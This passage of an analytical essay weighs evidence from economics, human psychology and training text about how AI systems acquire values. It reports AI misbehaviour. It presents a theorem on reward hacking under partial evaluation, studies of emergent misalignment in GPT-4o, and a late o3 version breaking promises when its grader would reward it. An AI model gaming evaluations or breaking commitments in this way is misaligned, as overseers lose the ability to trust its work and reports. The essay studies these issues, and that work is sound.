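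- Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the results.

An economist could write a model in which the principal overlooks a disastrous action. But Carlier and Davidson expect that the disaster would follow almost directly from that assumption, so we would learn little from the model. One reader objected that supply and demand is also a simple but useful model. That is fair, but supply and demand is useful because people can observe prices, whereas nobody can list the actions a principal has failed to imagine.

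Hanson's evidence therefore supports a rule about agents whose principals understand their options and can hold them to a contract. That rule may cover an AI system that a company can inspect, retrain and switch off, but it doesn't cover one that its owners can't restrain.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) also treats the reward as a contract, but assumes that the model is pushed to vary its answers instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one. The best reward is then different, which confirms how sensitive the results are to such assumptions.

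*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirshner and others in which language models played principals and agents. The principals chose a type of contract, and the agents chose how much costly effort to exert. The principals preferred enforceable incentives to trust, and the models came closer to the theory's predictions when they deliberated more. This is evidence about models that read about a payment in their instructions, and it doesn't extend to rewards in training, which a model usually never sees. The models may also have learned from economics textbooks how a rational agent behaves.

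### A theorem about reward hacking

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the two-task argument directly to AI. They assume that the quality of a model's work has several dimensions, that its evaluators cover only some of them, that the model responds to evaluation, and that its resources are limited. They prove, without reference to companies, that such a model puts too little effort into whatever its evaluators leave out.

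Their model gives each dimension an effective weight. With w for how much people value a dimension, r for how much the evaluation rewards it, and λ (lambda) for how far the evaluation drives the model's behaviour, the weight is:

- λr + (1 − λ)w for a dimension that the evaluators cover
- (1 − λ)w for a dimension that they don't

Suppose a model divides 100 units of effort between making its answers pleasant and making them accurate. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and people value both equally. The best division is 50 and 50, for a total quality of 14.1. If the evaluators reward only pleasantness, with w and r both equal to 1, the result depends on λ:

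| λ | Effort on pleasantness | Effort on accuracy | Total quality | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 | None |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 23% |

The theorem guarantees some loss, possibly small, relative to an ideal model with the same resources, not relative to the model before training. If training on the flawed measure also made the model more capable, so that it had 120 units to allocate, its quality with λ at 0.5 would be 14.7, which is better than that of an undistorted model with 100 units.

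Wang and Huang add that the problem grows as developers give models more tools, because the tools can interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 100 tools form 4,950. If every tool and every pair needs a check but developers check only the tools, their coverage falls from 18% to 2%. One could object that a grader can judge the final result, which depends on all the tools together. They answer that a single score is only one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the grader is. I don't think this answer works, because a single score that gave every dimension its true weight would cause no distortion. A model that maximized it would do exactly what people want. Distortion depends less on the number of scores than on whether they leave out something valuable.

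They also note that the theorem doesn't apply if quality has only one dimension, if the evaluation covers everything, as a formal proof checker sometimes can, or if the model ignores evaluation. The theorem also assumes that we can describe the model as maximizing a weighted sum, an assumption they propose to test but have not yet done so.

People usually conclude from teachers and airlines that chasing the measure makes things worse than before, which is a stronger conclusion than a loss relative to an ideal. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines when that happens. In one example, the value of a state of the world is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. An optimizer that maximizes only x will end at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, whatever its starting point. If x and y both start at 3, the total value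 falls from 6 to 4.25, but if both start at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25, even though all the beauty is lost.

Neth's condition for harm is that some unmeasured feature starts above its minimum, and that every attainable state where that feature is at its minimum is worse than the starting point. The condition covers schools, airlines and AI systems. But to apply it, we need to know how good things are now and how bad they can get, and we can't learn this from other cases. The condition also describes only the end point of optimization, so we can't use it to predict what happens if a developer stops training early.

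### How much firms in one industry differ

The theory gives a direction but not an amount, and we could learn the amount from companies only if they were reasonably alike. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reviews evidence that they are not. Economists rank the plants in an industry by total factor productivity, which is how much a plant produces from given amounts of labour, capital and materials. In narrowly defined US manufacturing industries, the plant at the 90th percentile produces on average 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India, the average ratio is more than five to one.

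The industry and the measured inputs therefore don't determine output, and by monotonicity neither does any coarser description, such as "is a company". Part of the gap may come from inputs missing from the data, such as more skilled workers. Syverson calls productivity "a measure of our ignorance" for this reason. Adding the missing inputs to the determinant would reduce the variation, but a reasoner can match cases only on what she can observe.

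A plant's past productivity predicts its future productivity better than its industry does. Syverson reports that a plant keeps roughly 60% to 80% of its productivity advantage from one year to the next. We would expect a plant that is 10% above average to be about 7% above it a year later and 2% above it after five years. These figures support a rule of thumb about the same plant in the near future. They concern efficiency, not gaming, so they don't measure how much companies differ in their treatment of unmeasured goals. But the airlines also differed in how they treated such goals, and we can't infer a specific amount of gaming for AI from a source population that varies this much.

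### Human learning as the source

In 2022, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed a different source: individual humans. Like Byrnes, they argued that anyone who wants to know how a learner acquires values should study how people acquire theirs. Everyone who cares about something in the world came to care about it through some process, and there are billions of people to examine.

Humans are a strong counterexample to the claim that a learner shaped by simple internal rewards can only come to care about those rewards. Most parents, for example, would refuse a drug that made them feel wonderful and forget their children.

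To project values from humans to AI, we would need something like this rule:

*Any two learners with the same learning process, the same built-in rewards and the same experiences acquire the same values.*

This may well be true, but no AI system matches a human on any of the three. Children learn with a body, from people who look after them, and with rewards such as warmth and company. A coarser rule that mentions only "learning from reward and experience" fails even among humans. Identical twins raised together share their genes and much of their upbringing, yet their personality test scores correlate at only about 0.5. People also differ enormously in how kindly they treat those weaker than themselves, which is the trait that matters most if AI systems become more powerful than people.

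A defender can reply that a mechanism can apply well beyond the cases in which it was first observed. No bird can lift a ton, but the principles that keep a bird in the air also work for a cargo plane. This is a good reason to look for the mechanism by which people acquire values. Engineers could apply what they saw in birds because they learned how lift depends on the size, shape and speed of a wing. Nobody has a comparable account of how a child's rewards turn into an adult's concern for strangers. Until then, the human case supports the conclusion that such a process exists, but not that a given way of training AI contains it.

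### Transmission through text

The claim that language models will behave like people because they learned from human text relies on one case having influenced the other, which a determination rule doesn't require. Developers train language models on human writing, so people are among the causes of what a model does.

We therefore need to know which human traits pass to models through text, rather than a rule that covers humans and models as members of one population. A trait has to leave a mark in text, the model has to acquire the trait from that text, and later training must not remove it. Tiredness fails at the second step, since a model can learn to write about being tired without its work getting worse as the day goes on. Honesty may partly fail at the first, because people write about keeping promises more consistently than they keep them.

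The implied terms in a worker's contract have a better chance of carrying over to AI. A model that has read millions of stories and complaints about broken vases can learn that people don't want them broken, something the robot of 2018 could not do. But learning this norm from text doesn't give the model the worker's other reasons for care, such as a job to lose. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems are still not constrained by the social norms and institutions people live in.

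Because transmission is causal, researchers can test it by changing the training text. In early 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues reported training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch while varying how much of the text described AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding stories of misbehaving AI made the models behave worse in tests, and adding stories of well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

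This supports a rule that, for models of that size trained in that way, how the training text portrays AI affects their behavior. It doesn't show that the models took on the character of the people who wrote the text. They learned from descriptions of machines, many of them fictional, and a model trained on human writing may come to resemble the villains and robots in it as easily as its authors.

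### Predicting human choices

The most ambitious attempt to make a model behave like people is Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contained more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. They held out a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur predicted those participants' choices better than the original Llama did and, in almost every experiment, better than the specialized models psychologists had built for that experiment. It still did well when the researchers changed the story around a task or added an option.

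Critics doubted that Centaur works like a mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could repeat strings of up to 256 digits, while people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the task description or replaced it with an instruction to always answer with the same letter. A person would have followed the instruction, but Centaur often kept predicting the choices people had made in the original experiment. It had apparently learned patterns in the answer sequences that it could use without understanding the question.

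These results are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Centaur's success supports the rule that the experiment and a participant's earlier choices largely determine the next choice, for tasks like the 160 and people like those who took part. The digit results show that a system can match people on that outcome without matching them on the abilities behind it. Centaur's success is also weak evidence about ordinary language models, since its makers had to train it on human choices to achieve it. Predicting what a person would choose also differs from choosing it oneself, as when a good poker player predicts a bad player's moves.

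### Repeating human experiments with language models

Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou tested ordinary models on a larger scale. They repeated 156 published psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 in place of the participants, and reported the following:

| Result | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The models reproduced a main effect found in people | 73% to 81% |
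| They reproduced an interaction, in which one factor changes the effect of another | 46% to 63% |
| They showed a significant effect where the original study had found none | 68% to 83% |

The last row changes how we should read the first, because a model that shows an effect in most studies, whether or not people do, will reproduce many real effects without being much like a person. The models' effects were also considerably larger than the human ones, and the models did worse on studies of sensitive subjects such as race and gender. The experiments support only a statistical rule about the direction of well-known effects. They don't support conclusions about how large an effect is or whether it exists.

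Some of the agreement may also come from memorization, because the studies were public and could have been described in the models' training data. In that case the results still came from humans, but the models learned them as facts about people rather than acquiring the same habits.

In 2025, Yuan Gao and colleagues used a game to show a further difference that averages can hide. Two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20 dollars and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one dollar less than the other gets an extra 20 dollars. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. When Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the game in 2012, 32% of their students chose 17, 30% chose 18, 12% chose 19 and 6% chose 20. Most of the language models that Gao and colleagues tested chose 19 or 20 nearly every time,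 and changing their instructions or fine-tuning them mostly failed to make them more human.

Two students picked at random make the same choice only about 22% of the time, so being human doesn't determine a person's choice in this game. The phrase "behaves like a human" therefore doesn't specify a single answer for a model to give. At best, a model could reproduce the spread of human answers, but the tested models' answers varied far too little. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be closer to people or further from them.

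### Models as characters

Some developers explain the mixture of human and inhuman behaviour by treating a model's usual personality as a character. Researchers at Anthropic described one version of this idea, the "persona selection model", in early 2026. To predict text by many different writers, a language model has to learn to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant. On this view, human-like traits come from the character, while stranger failures may come from the underlying system that produces it.

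OpenAI found some evidence for this when it studied emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Miles Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning on bad answers, and found a pattern that was stronger in the misaligned versions. In ordinary text, the same pattern was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. When they artificially strengthened the pattern, the model behaved worse, and when they suppressed it, the model behaved better. Training the misaligned model on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore its good behavior.

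This is the closest thing to an observation of human writing influencing a model's conduct, because the researchers could trace the influence inside the model and intervene on it. It supports the narrow rule that in GPT-4o the strength of this pattern affects the model's behavior across many subjects. It gives no reason to expect a model to behave like the average person. The selected character may be kinder than most people or much worse, depending on which part of the text later training draws on.

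The account will probably also explain less as developers add more reinforcement learning, which rewards results whether or not any character in the text would have produced them. For example, the late version of o3 usually broke its promise when it believed that its grader would reward this. A learned tendency to do whatever scores well would explain that behavior at least as simply as the character of a ruthless employee would.
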